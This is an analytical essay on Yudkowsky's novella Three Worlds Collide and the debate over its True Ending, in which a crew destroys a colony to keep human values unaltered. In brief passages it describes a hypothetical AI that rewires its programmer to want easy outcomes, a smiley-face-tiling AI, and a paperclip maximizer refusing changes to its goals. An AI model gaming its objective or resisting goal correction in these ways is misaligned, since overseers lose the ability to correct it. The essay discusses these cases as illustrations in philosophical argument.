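# "True Ending: Sacrificial Fire" in Three Worlds Collide: the debate over preserving human values

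## The story, its two endings and how the second became the true one

*Three Worlds Collide* is a science-fiction novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence researcher and advocate of "friendly" AI. He published it in eight parts in early 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about self-deception. He posted an introduction on 30 January. The last three parts followed on 4, 5 and 6 February, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, *[SEQ RERUN] True Ending* and *[SEQ RERUN] Epilogue*, posts from a later rerun of the series on the forum LessWrong.

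Yudkowsky says he wrote the story "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics", along with other questions of rational conduct. Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes a moral claim true. A naturalistic answer does not appeal to anything outside the natural world, such as divine commands. In Yudkowsky's version, "right" refers to what humans value, and an alien species can be clever, honest and well informed without wanting what is right. He writes in the introduction that the story proved "widely popular and widely criticized". Readers have argued most persistently about the ending, in which a human crew destroys a colony of fifteen billion people to stop a kind and more advanced species from reaching the rest of humanity and removing its capacity for pain.

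### Three species at one star

The opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, describes a future in which AI and molecular nanotechnology never worked and biotechnology only partly worked. Humans have still spread across the stars using starlines, which are faster-than-light links between pairs of stars. More than a billion starlines lead away from the Sun, and their destinations are so unpredictable that no world anyone has visited lies within range of Earth's telescopes. Most colonies are a single jump from Earth. If two groups of stars lose the starline connecting them, people in one group are very unlikely to find the other again, as Yudkowsky confirmed to a reader who doubted it.

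A research ship, the *Impossible Possible World*, leaves the colony system Huygens to investigate a starline that has flared. At the far end, its crew finds the remains of a nova and, within a day or so, two alien ships. The ships meet because the nova made every starline out of that system flare at once, which drew in every civilisation with a line leading there.

The first aliens, whom the crew calls Babyeaters, are crystalline and less technologically advanced than humans. A parent spawns about a hundred children, and the adults eat nearly all of them at an age closer to a human preteen than to a baby. The children can talk, and they run and protest. The ship's Engineer works out that a swallowed child's brain takes about a month to break down, probably in great pain. The custom began as population control among ancestors who could not feed all their young, and the tribes punished any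 parent who spared a child. Honour, friendship and loyalty grew out of the same emotions, so the Babyeater word for "good" literally means eating children. They could now engineer themselves to have one child at a time but do not want to. They are also peaceful and generous. They hand over a large part of their archive unprompted, and they hold their fire even after learning that humans do not eat children. Lord Akon, who commands the human ship, refuses to fire on them for that reason, though some of his officers want an invasion to rescue the young.

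The Superhappies arrive next. A single biological system stores both their genes and their thoughts, so they share thoughts through sex. They have abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves, and they feel the suffering of others as their own. Learning about the Babyeaters disables their regular crew, and three emergency officers take over. One of them, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, speaks for the species and tells the humans that their children do not share their elaborate reasons for keeping pain and only want it to stop. The human crew estimates that Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans. The Superhappy ship grows by 2% an hour, fast enough to split in two every thirty-five hours. Nobody aboard the *Impossible* believes humanity could win a war against them.

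### The offer

The Lady 3rd proposes to blend the values of the three species until each can live with the others, and to compensate each for the changes it makes.

| Species | Gives up | Takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment, romantic troubles | Bearing extra infants and eating most of them shortly before they would become conscious |
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; bodily pain, embarrassment, romantic troubles | Eating their children at a stage before consciousness |
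| Superhappies | Their taste for simple pleasures alone, provided that total pleasure does not fall significantly | The same eating of infants; more complex pleasures; art that humans enjoy; a sense of humour, though without lying |

The infant-eating is meant to compensate the Babyeaters, who think a universe with more of it is better. To compensate humanity in the same way, the Superhappies will become a civilisation that humans can admire more. They also offer a gift that their translator renders only as "untranslatable 2". It is part of what they exchange during sex, and the Lady 3rd believes it would deepen human love. When Akon later brings up technology, she says that her people will look favourably on requests.

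The Lady 3rd expects the Babyeaters to refuse the terms and plans to change them by force, and the crew understands that humans would also be changed by force if they refused. Akon still finds the terms fair. He points out that the Superhappies have offered humanity more than his crew was going to offer the Babyeaters.

### Two stars to choose from

While the officers argue, the Engineer reports that one physical constant in the Babyeater archive is ten orders of magnitude larger than the figure in human textbooks. A test with the ship's own drive shows that the Babyeater figure is correct. Human physicists had falsified theirs long ago to hide the fact that any ship with a medium-sized star drive can make a star go supernova, which also destroys its starlines.

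The Lord Pilot at once proposes blowing up the star where the three species met. That would cut the Superhappies off from humanity and kill only the crew, and the officers readily accept this. Then Akon reminds them that the Superhappies' only known route to the Babyeaters runs through the same star, as does humanity's. If they destroy it, nobody can ever reach the Babyeater children, who will go on dying inside their parents indefinitely. The officers drop the plan, and Akon tells the Lady 3rd that he himself is inclined to accept the Superhappies' proposal. The Babyeaters have already refused, so the Superhappies destroy the Babyeaters' ship and leave to transform that species first. They expect to need several weeks before they come for humanity.

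Nobody at the table thinks of destroying Huygens, which is one jump back towards Earth, on the path the Superhappies would have to take into human space. Doing so would cut that path but leave the one between the Superhappies and the Babyeaters open, so the children could still be rescued, but people live in Huygens.

### The readers' challenge

Yudkowsky released the parts daily, so readers were arguing about the dilemma before they knew the outcome. The science-fiction novelist Peter Watts recommended the series in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* while it was still running. He likened it to a first-contact story by a Jonathan Swift who knew game theory, and Yudkowsky later put that line at the top of the novella. Watts admired the comedy and the aliens' biology, and urged people to catch up "before the genocide starts". He had not seen either ending, so his praise was not an endorsement of one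 or the other. Commenters on his post were already divided. One thought that the Babyeaters were simply wrong and that the Superhappies were unable to recognise a way of life as valid as their own. Another complained that the Superhappies' arrival let the humans off too lightly, since somebody else would now do the rescuing.

Part five ends as the Lord Pilot lunges forward and the Ship's Confessor, behind him, swings out a stunner. The Confessor guards the crew's sanity. Only he may carry the weapon, he may use it only on someone who has broken down mentally, and his order forbids him to command. Yudkowsky listed two continuations. In the first, the Confessor stuns the Lord Pilot. Yudkowsky left the second blank and said it would become the True Ending only if a commenter suggested it before the first ending appeared the next day. Otherwise, the first would be the true one.

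Only the label of "true" ending was at stake, since Yudkowsky told readers that they would get the same three remaining instalments either way. He had finished one ending, noticed another possibility and written that up too, so commenters were guessing at a text that already existed. Yudkowsky himself had thought of blowing up Earth before he thought of Huygens. When a reader asked why, he answered that Huygens just had not crossed his mind.

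Some commenters wanted to blackmail the Superhappies with the threat of a supernova, and others wanted to warn the Babyeaters. Several suspected that the aliens had hypnotised Akon. One reasoned that if the first option was to cooperate, then the second must be to defect, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and that the correct way to defect was to destroy Huygens. Another traced the starlines and reached the same answer, but assumed that Huygens was thinly settled or that the crew could evacuate it, neither of which holds in the True Ending. Even with that assumption, this commenter was unsure about destroying Huygens.

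The names come from visual novels, interactive stories whose plots often branch to two endings. Yudkowsky explained that such pairs are called "Normal" and "True", or "True" and "Good", depending on which is sadder, and that the True Ending is the one that happened in the fictional world. The label therefore establishes what happened to Huygens, but not whether the crew chose well, and many readers think it did not. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a wiki about storytelling, lists a preference for the Normal Ending among the most common reactions to the story.

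### Normal Ending: "Last Tears"

With the Lord Pilot stunned, the ship goes home and humanity accepts. A few weeks later Akon stands on a hotel balcony on Earth, under guard because many people want to hurt him, and watches crowds wait for the Superhappies. A quarter of his crew has committed suicide. So have many people on Earth, often killing their children too, and the government will not publish figures. It has hidden the deaths from the Superhappies, who would have tried to prevent them.

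The Superhappies have already changed their own tastes, as they promised, and their once ugly ships descend in iridescent crystal that a human or a Babyeater would find beautiful. The crowd does not panic. Akon steps into a capsule, pinches his arm hard to feel pain once more, and cries. The last line is "And he lived happily ever after."

### True Ending: "Sacrificial Fire"

Here the Confessor stuns Akon. He had no authority to do this, since he admits that Akon was sane. He did it because Akon was honest and would have kept his word to the Superhappies. The Confessor then takes command, breaking his oath again.

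An earlier conversation with Akon reveals that the Confessor is more than five hundred years old and one of the few people left who were born before star travel. When a younger generation legalised rape, he and others who remembered the ancient world thought the future had gone wrong, and they came close to overthrowing the government. They held back, and many became Confessors, who advise but do not rule. He told Akon that people like him must never steer humanity. Now he says of his act that he is not steering, "just stepping in front of a bullet".

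The ship returns to Huygens, and its crew stakes nearly everything it owns on a new contract in the prediction market, where traders bet on future events and the price of a bet tracks how likely they think the event is. The bet is that in three hours and forty-one minutes the starline from Huygens to Earth will become impassable, that every human still in the system will die within thirty minutes after that, and that no human will ever pass through again. A note tells anyone with a starship to fill it with children and go. Yudkowsky told readers that the deadline is just how long a star of that size takes to blow up.

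The President of the Huygens Central Clearinghouse, who speaks for the colony, calls the ship. The Lord Pilot, in Akon's chair, tells her that the crew has met aliens with better technology and incompatible values. When she asks whether they mean to wipe out humanity, he replies only that they are skilled with biotechnology. She never hears the terms of the offer, but she works out that the ship itself will destroy her star and kill fifteen billion people.

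The evacuation has already begun, but the time allowed is too short to save even a tenth of the planet's children. The President says that with eight hours, ships from Earth could evacuate the whole planet. Her Confessor objects that any added chance of the aliens arriving first puts humanity's future at risk. She answers that nobody knows how close the aliens are or whether the method will work, and that a failed attempt might burn the planet without closing the starline. When she demands at least nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship if the crew refuses, her Confessor stuns her.

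The crew does not tell her that the Superhappies had spoken of several weeks. But in the Normal Ending a Superhappy embassy ship follows close behind the *Impossible*, and Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that a delay of eight days would have made the Superhappies' arrival practically certain, though he gave no such estimate for eight hours.

The Engineer starts a runaway reaction in the star. The crew sends its final report while ships are still fleeing down the line to Earth. The report ends with the Lord Pilot shouting, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

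The epilogue, "Atonement", covers the nine minutes before the blast reaches the ship. Vessels full of children drift where the starline used to be, too late because their crews stopped to load one more child. The Engineer, whose home planet this was, says that they have just killed fifteen billion people. The Confessor reveals that at seventeen he raped and murdered a girl, and that he had wondered whether this act might finally make up for it. He says that the officer who dropped the bomb on Hiroshima could never have cut seventy thousand throats one at a time, but that a button is easy to press for someone who believes he is protecting his tribe. When the Lord Pilot asks whether he means that they did wrong, the Confessor says no, and adds that "right or wrong, the belief is all it takes."

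The Lady Sensory, another officer, suggests that the Engineer let the Confessor stun him, to spare him the suffering of the last minutes. The Engineer refuses, reasoning that if hurting is that great a crime, then the Superhappies are right. When another officer asks the Confessor whether he can now die without regrets, he laughs and starts to answer, and the story stops in the middle of a word.

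## The case for destroying Huygens: keeping human values unchanged

Humans would presumably be glad of the change once the Superhappies had made it. Defenders of the crew can accept this and still deny that it is a reason to agree to it beforehand.

### Whose approval counts

If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want anyone murdered and can predict that he would act on the new desire. He would be pleased with the pill after taking it, but he decides whether to take it by the values he has now. The example comes from writing about goal-directed AI, and Yudkowsky had made the same point about himself by around 2006. He wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that his fellow humans not die.

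An agent deciding whether to let its values change from U to V uses U to judge both the future with the change and the future without it. V matters only for predicting what the agent would do after the change. Future contentment can still count, because most people's present values include wanting people to be happy, but it is one good among others. The agent's later approval of the change, based on V, is not an additional reason to make it.

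In the Normal Ending, Akon reflects that the survivors, once they think more like Superhappies, will regret far more strongly that so many parents killed their children. They will also regret that nobody ate the infants' bodies. The second regret would be sincere, but it is hard to see why it should guide anyone now.

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a blog post of August 2008, Yudkowsky shows what goes wrong if later satisfaction settles the matter. He imagines an AI that is supposed to do what its programmer wants, and that scores outcomes like this:

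| | Programmer weakly wants X | Programmer strongly wants Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of X exist | +20 | 0 |
| 30 of Y exist | 0 | +60 |

If X is hard to obtain and Y, which might be iron atoms, is easy, the AI does best by altering the programmer until he craves Y and then supplying plenty of it. Capping the scores would not help, because the AI would still gain by making him want something it was almost certain to deliver. A ban on altering him would also stop the AI from talking to him, since talking to people alters them. Yudkowsky says humans do not judge futures this way, because if they did, they would gladly let someone modify them to want something easy to get.

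One reader of the post thought that people do that when they take up ascetic philosophies, and asked whether anyone would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another answered that ascetics change what they want as a means and leave their terminal values alone. That answer works for the juice but less well for education or parenthood, which people choose knowing that they may come to care about new things for their own sake. But under the argument from present values, people can accept a change if they judge it worthwhile by what they care about now, and plenty of people who want a family judge that change to be worth it.

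A bigger difficulty is that any agent can make this argument, whatever its values. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would refuse any modification that stopped it wanting them, and the Babyeaters can refuse the Superhappies' terms on the same grounds. When Akon protests that humans chose to keep their pain, the Lady 3rd replies, "That matters less to our values than to yours." Gandhi's pill therefore explains why humans would resist, but it doesn't show that they would be right to resist.

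### What "right" refers to

In *The Meaning of Right*, published in July 2008, six months before the story, Yudkowsky argues that the word "right" stands for one enormous question. The question covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and more considerations than anyone could write down. It is fixed, so its answer is not simply whatever a person happens to want. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill, he might well kill, but killing would still not be right, because the word would refer to the same question as before.

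The August post makes the point with two calculators. When someone types 2 + 3, the first works out what 2 + 3 is. The second works out what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first calculator.

On this account, the Babyeaters and the Superhappies are asking different questions from humans, not answering the human question wrongly. The Confessor makes this point when Akon, shaken by the Lady 3rd, wonders whether humanity took a wrong path long ago. The Confessor says that neither species is evidence that it did, and asks whether Akon would prefer a life free of pain and sorrow, having sex all day long. Akon says not really, and the Confessor answers, "You have judged. What else is there?"

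If the Superhappies altered every human, what is right would stay the same, but nobody would be left who fully cared about it. Defenders weigh this loss against the deaths at Huygens. *The Meaning of Right* contains a small version of the trade. Yudkowsky's stock example of a right act is pulling a child off railway tracks, but he judges that saving the child would not be right if it left everyone on Earth unable to love. The Superhappies' offer is much milder, because humans would still love one another, and the Lady 3rd thinks they would do it better.

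The philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the question behind each person's "should" could stay fixed. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he asked where that question comes from. If someone's preferences change, did they mean something different by "should" before and after, or were they mistaken at one of those times? What if their preferences changed only because they had learned something? If the meaning changes, altered humans could truthfully say that accepting the offer was right in their sense of the word. Ord called the position a form of moral anti-realism, which denies that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. Yudkowsky concedes that no moral argument could persuade every possible mind, but does not think human morality needs one that could.

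Ord's question about learning matters more for Huygens. For Yudkowsky, "right" covers both what people value today and the arguments that would sway them if they heard them, so he can say that people who once accepted slavery were mistaken. Readers disagreed about how open people should be to new moral arguments. When one commenter refused to take seriously the moral arguments of people who had been reprogrammed to love murder, another asked whether a time traveller from 1800 could dismiss the case against slavery in the same way.

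Yudkowsky's theory could also support the Superhappies. If humans would agree to give up pain after hearing every argument and thinking for long enough, then giving it up was right, and the crew killed fifteen billion people to prevent it. The theory does not establish whether humans would agree, and Yudkowsky writes that "you can't actually use it to settle debates" without building a friendly AI. The case for the crew therefore depends on what humans actually value.

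### More than pleasure

In her appeal to humanity, the Lady 3rd says that humans prefer pleasure to its absence. Defenders of the crew think this is true but incomplete. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he would never take them. When Stock answered that they would be far more fun than the real thing, Yudkowsky said that was why he would make sure never to start.

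He wants an actual discovery and a person who takes joy in it, and the pill supplies only the joy. He does not claim that discovery matters apart from anyone's experience of it. A screensaver drawing beautiful pictures in a locked room has no value to him. He would also refuse to live in a simulated world among mindless companions, even if a second pill made him forget that it was simulated. The things he values for their own sake include art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship.

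One reader objected that if someone values a thing that others do not, it must be because valuing it makes them happy. Under the stricter test already set out in the post, reducing every value to happiness requires showing that happiness is the only result people care about, not merely that it is always one of the results. For example, someone who takes ibuprofen for a headache in order to finish writing wants both the relief and the finished writing. The reader's claim passes this test only by defining happiness as the final goal, as the reader more or less admitted.

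The Superhappies' offer differs from the pill in that they would leave humans their art and take on more complex pleasures themselves, which is why many readers deny that it amounts to wireheading. The post's discussion of freedom applies more directly to the offer. Yudkowsky writes that "the presence or absence of an external puppet master" can affect how much he values an otherwise identical outcome. He could prefer a future that humans reached by their own efforts to one with the same art and the same joy that they did not. Under the offer, the Superhappies decide which parts of human nature stay.

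He added two arguments shortly before the story appeared. In the Fun Theory posts, from December 2008 and January 2009, he considered what would make a future worth living in, and treated challenge as part of the answer. *Value is Fragile*, from the end of January, argues that leaving out a single human value could ruin everything else. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. This is a good reason to be wary of anyone who edits human nature, even with good intentions, but it does not show that the rest of human nature depends on pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble.

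One commenter did not believe that a society like Akon's would value pain for its own sake. The commenter argued that people keep pain because they do not know how to remove it without damaging other things they care about, and that the Lady 3rd ought to understand this and offer to find a way to remove it without that damage.

Two of the crew defend pain in the story. The Lord Pilot toasts occasional unhappiness, and the Engineer refuses the stunner and says that these last moments are as real as any others in their lives. The Pilot tells him, "It could be worse. You could not hurt." For a man who has just helped to kill fifteen billion people, hurting is part of grasping what he did. This is a persuasive case for keeping grief and guilt, but a much weaker one for keeping physical pain such as toothache. In their terms, the Superhappies name only bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles,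 although the crowds in the Normal Ending expect all their sorrows to end.

### Forced change as killing

Some readers thought that changing people this much would kill them. One commenter argued that lobotomizing him would in effect be murder, because the person he was would no longer exist. He thought the same of a procedure that turned him into a completely different person with no ill effects. He said that forcing all Jews to give up Judaism and leave Israel would in effect be genocide, because there would be no Jews as they understand themselves. He also considered it genocide to permanently change a whole species' biology, psychology and culture.

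Another commenter replied that a culture is not a person. Using arguments and money to persuade people to abandon their religion would end a culture without murdering anybody. Forcing people to behave differently is not murder either, though it might be another crime, such as slavery, or no crime at all if it stopped them eating their children. One could also leave the adults as they are and alter only children who are not yet conscious. Yet this commenter agreed that altering a brain until it is effectively someone else's is murder, because the victim loses their future. The two therefore disagreed about how much a brain must change before changing it counts as murder.

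For humans the offer falls somewhere in between. Akon expects the result to be less than human, "but not all that much less". In the Normal Ending he thinks about the suicides and wonders whether death is a smaller change, since it turns every part of a person into nothing at once. The supernova does the same to the people at Huygens, so even if altering people partly kills them, a defender has to hold that this partial loss to all the rest of humanity is worse than the complete deaths at Huygens. At least one reader held this view, thinking human individuality worth practically any number of lives. About half a year after reading the story, the same reader woke up screaming with the thought "It's WRONG to be right!"

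The two commenters were arguing about the Babyeaters, which makes the argument awkward for the crew, because their choice of star leaves the Superhappies free to change the Babyeaters by force. Anyone who calls forced change genocide has to explain why it is acceptable in the Babyeaters' case. The obvious answer is that the Babyeaters are killing their children, but this means accepting that forced change is sometimes justified, and the Superhappies say that human children are suffering too. Yudkowsky had raised a similar question in *The Meaning of Right*, whether one could justify forcing a psychopath to swallow a pill that made him more human, but left it for another post.

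### Compromise without end

The dilution argument is about the effect of repeated compromises. Humanity has met two alien species in about a day, and Akon suspects that nearly every other species it meets will have values that humans find horrible. If humanity compromised with each species and gave every newcomer half the say, human values would keep a quarter of their weight after two compromises and less than a thousandth after ten. If humans and all the species they had met shared the weight equally, the human share would shrink more slowly, to a third now and a hundredth once there were a hundred species. One commenter wrote that a policy of compromise would dilute everyone's values "into oblivion", but doubted that a deal with the Superhappies alone would be very bad.

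This arithmetic treats every gain for one species as a loss for another. But when species care about different things, they can compromise without giving up much. Several readers said they would not much mind eating infants that had never been conscious. Counting by parties can also be manipulated. One commenter proposed destroying Earth's star so that the Superhappies would have to compromise separately with each surviving pocket of humanity, with each compromise making the overall result more human.

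Another commenter reasoned that if Huygens is worth destroying, Earth may be too, because some branch of a scattered humanity will survive as long as humans split up faster than aliens find them. Someone replied that humans would have to keep splitting up, and that fast-growing civilisations would eventually fill the universe anyway. Destroying Huygens postpones the problem, perhaps for a very long time, because starlines make a second meeting with the Superhappies very unlikely.

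### Yudkowsky's comments and the comparison with AI

All The Tropes assumes that Yudkowsky meant readers to find the True Ending more compelling, and treats the many who do not as a sign that the story failed. His comments at the time fit that assumption, though he did not say in them that the crew was right. He wrote that the Superhappies are as nice as an alien species can be while remaining "irrevocably opposed to human values", and so nice that some of his readers agreed with them. He added, "I do wonder how that's going to turn out in real life."

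"Irrevocably" is a strong word. If human values include whatever arguments would persuade humans, then readers who found the Superhappies persuasive are some evidence against it. In his last remark, he seems worried about those readers. He did not say which real-life case he had in mind, but he had written in *The Meaning of Right* that he took up metaethics because he wanted to build an AI that does what is right.

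One of Yudkowsky's readers called the Superhappies a biological version of his smiley-face example, in which an AI meant to make people happy fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. The reader argued that the Superhappies could not really be trying to make humans happy, because they did not understand human brains. Another objected that a species that wants to stop the suffering of helpless victims is surely nice in some sense. A third thought that both alien species were too easy to understand, and that a real alien or AI could be far stranger.

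One argument against the crew draws on Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. A commenter pointed out that, by the logic of defecting against the Superhappies, anyone who expects people's values not to converge ought to exterminate those they disagree with before the AI is strong enough to stop them. The commenter did not find this conclusion appealing. Yudkowsky can reply that he expects humans to agree with each other far more than they would with aliens, but his own readers disagreed about the Superhappies.

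## The case for accepting the Superhappies' offer

Many of those readers would have accepted the offer, or at least preferred it to what the crew did. Nobody knows how common this view is among all the story's readers, but those who hold it have explained why.

### What humanity would lose

One commenter on the True Ending found nothing important that humanity would give up under the terms. People would eat infants that had never been conscious, and would feel no disgust. Art and science would advance with Superhappy technology, sex would improve, and people would have new emotions to enjoy. Another reader wrote "I want untranslatable 2!", but would have negotiated first to keep more of what matters to humans.

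Others thought about safety. One would have accepted the offer to get the Superhappies' technology, since the next aliens might be just as advanced and less friendly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, posted three days after the story ended, also thought that humanity needed powerful allies more than its "precious aches and pains". This commenter had never needed stitches or had a broken heart, and did not feel deprived. That is weak evidence about abolishing pain, because a person who has avoided injury can still feel pain, and may have avoided injury partly because of that ability.

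Many readers would accept the offer only on certain conditions. One wanted an assurance that removing pain would not damage the rest of the human mind, and that the infants would never have been conscious. If they were going to be conscious, this reader would "blow up Huygens twice as hard".

The phrase "never conscious" makes the infants sound easier to dismiss than they are. The Lady 3rd says that her people could give the altered Babyeater young an instinct to flee and scream, and to make simple spoken objections, while keeping them from becoming self-aware until after the hunt. One reader was untroubled by eating infants like these. He objected to cannibalism because it involves killing people and spreads disease, and he was curious to taste meat grown from his own cells. Another found the whole proposal ridiculous and was amazed that anyone defended it. A ridiculous proposal isn't necessarily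 harmful, but anyone who accepts this one has to trust the Superhappies to know exactly where consciousness begins. The Superhappies have a strong reason to get that right, since they feel the suffering of others as their own.

### Are the Superhappies wireheads?

The analysis on All The Tropes interprets the Lord Pilot's last shout as a refusal to become a wirehead, and argues that the plot undermines him. People dislike wireheading because a wirehead gives up friends, creative work and discovery. The page's example is rats that press a pedal to stimulate their own brains until they die, although its author admits having no citation for this. The Superhappies, however, have friends, invent things, and came to the nova out of curiosity. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. The page replaces the pig with a satisfied Archimedes, and argues that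 this makes Mill's preference for Socrates much harder to defend.

A commenter on *Interlude with the Confessor*, the fourth part of the story, had already made this point. Akon answered "not really" to a life of sex without pain or sorrow, but the commenter answered "quite possibly", because the Superhappies explore the universe and learn while being happy.

Supporters of the offer are right that accepting it would not be wireheading, which cuts pleasure off from achievement and relationships. It is less clear that the Superhappies' own way of life has everything humans care about. The Superhappies take on complex pleasures and a sense of humour only as part of the bargain, so the comparison with Archimedes fits them better after the bargain than before it.

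The analysis also compares two ways of living, but the crew has to decide whether to let someone else replace one with the other. A person could think Archimedes had the better life and still object to a surgeon who turned Socrates into Archimedes without asking. One commenter said he would complain less about the result than about the change coming abruptly and from outside.

A commenter called HughRistik thought that humans would keep more of what they were if they controlled the changes themselves. He doubted that anyone could remove pain and negative emotions from a human brain and leave everything else as it was. The first attempt, he thought, would probably leave people happy but insane. The Superhappies would then have to stabilise them, and because there has never been a sane human brain without suffering to copy, they would use their own psychology as the model. Without shame and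 guilt, people would also treat each other worse, so the Superhappies would have to remove their aggression too. Each repair would require another, until the result was more Superhappy than human.

A second reader agreed, and suggested that followers of the blog were especially likely to miss the danger because they already had their own ideas about how to reduce suffering safely and assumed the Superhappies had the same plans.

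This is the best reason to refuse, but it depends on facts about brains that the story doesn't establish. HughRistik admitted this, and wanted a second part to the Normal Ending that would show the changes going wrong. Without one, readers can assume that the Superhappies are able to do exactly what they promise, as many of those who would accept the offer do.

### Would anyone choose to add pain?

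The crew may also have refused because people overvalue what they already have. One commenter suspected that this bias explains part of the human wish to stay the same, and pointed out that a five-year-old is very different from the same person at fifteen or twenty-five.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had studied this problem a few years earlier. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the way things are. One of its examples is a survey of electricity customers in California. Researchers asked a group with a reliable supply and a group with a much less reliable one to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second chose what they already had. Fewer than 6% in each group chose what the other group had.

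When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse, their test for the bias is to ask whether changing it in the other direction would be worse too. Someone who says yes is claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few amounts can have this property, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one did, and the person ought to explain why it does.

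Bostrom and Ord applied the reversal test to raising human intelligence, but it also works for pain. Hardly anyone would want a broken finger to hurt twice as much. Someone who thinks halving the pain would also be bad has to explain why evolution, which selects for reproduction and not for happiness, happened to set pain at the best level.

This supports a smaller change than the Superhappies want. A person could agree that there should be less pain and still want to keep some. Removing pain entirely is the largest reduction possible, and Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less conclusive about very large changes, because the best amount is more likely to lie somewhere between the old amount and the new one.

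If the Superhappies had already altered people to feel no pain, those people's answer about whether to add it would count for little, for the same reason that Gandhi's approval after taking the pill does. Bostrom and Ord's second test avoids this difficulty. They imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless they prevent it. Adding more poison would be absurd, so the higher intelligence must be good.

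Another version of the story involves an infection that makes every injury hurt more and a permanent treatment that offsets it. When the infection dies out, injuries hurt less than they did before it. Few people, judging by ordinary human values, would demand a drug to bring the old pain back. But many would want some kind of warning restored if the treatment left them unable to feel a burn.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to answer the charge of bias, and all four can be applied to the Superhappies' offer. The present level may have evolved because it was useful, but Akon's society has medicine that his ancestors lacked. The transition may be too great a burden, although Bostrom and Ord point out that people bear such burdens once and the benefits last. They were thinking of burdens like rewriting school curricula, whereas the transition in the Normal Ending includes a wave of suicides.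 The change may be risky, as HughRistik argues. It may also turn people into different people, but Bostrom and Ord reply, like the commenter, that nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlooked another way of answering it.

One reader thought the True Ending was "right" only in the sense that typical people today would do the same, because they would be so afraid of alteration that they would let many of their own kind die to avoid it. The reader saw the same thinking in opponents of extending the human lifespan, and was not confident that rational people should act this way.

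The story partly supports this comparison. The Confessor remembers that he watched all four of his grandparents wither and die and did not protest, because he thought it was normal. His society has since ended ageing, and nobody in the story wants it back. However, a longer life gives most people more of what they already value, whereas some people think that losing all pain would take something away, and they could be right even if bias explains their view.

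### Children who have not agreed to suffer

One reader described the True Ending as a win for everyone except the Superhappies. Another replied that he was forgetting the human children, who are in a similar position to the Babyeater children because they suffer only because adults want them to, and before they have absorbed any philosophy that makes it acceptable. Someone else pointed out that he had also forgotten the people of Huygens.

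Akon feels the force of this argument before he hears the offer. He tells the Confessor that his training in metaethics makes no difference when he looks at the Lady 3rd and wonders why "we humans only partially numb the area" when a ten-year-old with a broken finger is screaming in front of them. The Confessor replies that human brains react with alarm to disagreement, then asks what Akon himself would prefer. This does not answer Akon's question, which was about a child.

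The crew can point out that a broken finger is far less terrible than a month of dying in a parent's stomach. This is a good reason to rescue the Babyeater children first, but it doesn't justify leaving the human child in pain. The crew could also say that human children grow up and are glad to have had the full range of human experience, whereas most Babyeater children never get the chance. But if the gratitude of altered humans would not justify the Superhappies in altering them, it is hard to see how the gratitude of grown children could justify their parents in having let them suffer.

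Parents make children endure unpleasant things, such as injections, for benefits the children do not yet understand. This is justified when the pain is necessary for the benefit. In Akon's example, the doctors could numb the finger completely, and he cannot think of a reason they don't.

A commenter on *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part, proposed a way to meet the objection without giving up pain for good. The Superhappies could switch pain off by default and let anyone who wanted it switch it back on. No child would suffer without choosing to, and adults who think pain is part of being human could keep it. Nobody in the story suggests this to the Superhappies, who might still have refused because an adult who chose to suffer would distress them too.

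### David Pearce and the abolition of suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce developed the fullest philosophical version of the Superhappies' aim. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, he argues that humans should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life.

Pain makes people pull their hands out of the fire, but Pearce argues that a warning does not have to hurt. If someone's experience ranged from pleasant to ecstatic, a drop towards the merely pleasant could alert them to a problem and prompt them to fix it. He distinguishes this from wireheading, in which pleasure stays at its maximum whatever happens and so carries no information. People could keep most of their preferences, friendships and projects, and enjoy them more. If he is right, HughRistik's chain of repairs might never start, because the brain would still have a way to register injury,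 failure or guilt. Nobody has tested on a whole population whether a mild drop in pleasure would stop a child from touching a stove as reliably as a burn does.

Pearce wants to change predators so that they no longer kill, for much the same reason that the Superhappies want to change the Babyeaters. One reader of the story had assumed that nobody wants to modify lions to eat vegetables, and asked why anyone should then care about the Babyeaters.

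Pearce's programme rests on a form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than anything else. Since R. N. Smart raised the point in 1958, critics have objected that this view implies that we should painlessly kill everyone. But someone who rejects the view can still support much of what Pearce proposes if they think that suffering is bad and that people can have the things they value without it. Pearce also expects humans to make the change themselves, partly through parents choosing genes for their children. His arguments therefore support the Superhappies' goal more than their right to impose it.

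### Human values change anyway

Human values have already changed a great deal in the story, although defenders of the crew speak of keeping them unchanged. When the Confessor tells Akon that sex without consent was once illegal, Akon imagines how boring flirting must have been. He asks whether the people who opposed changing the law were prudes, and how much money they lost betting that it would lead to disaster.

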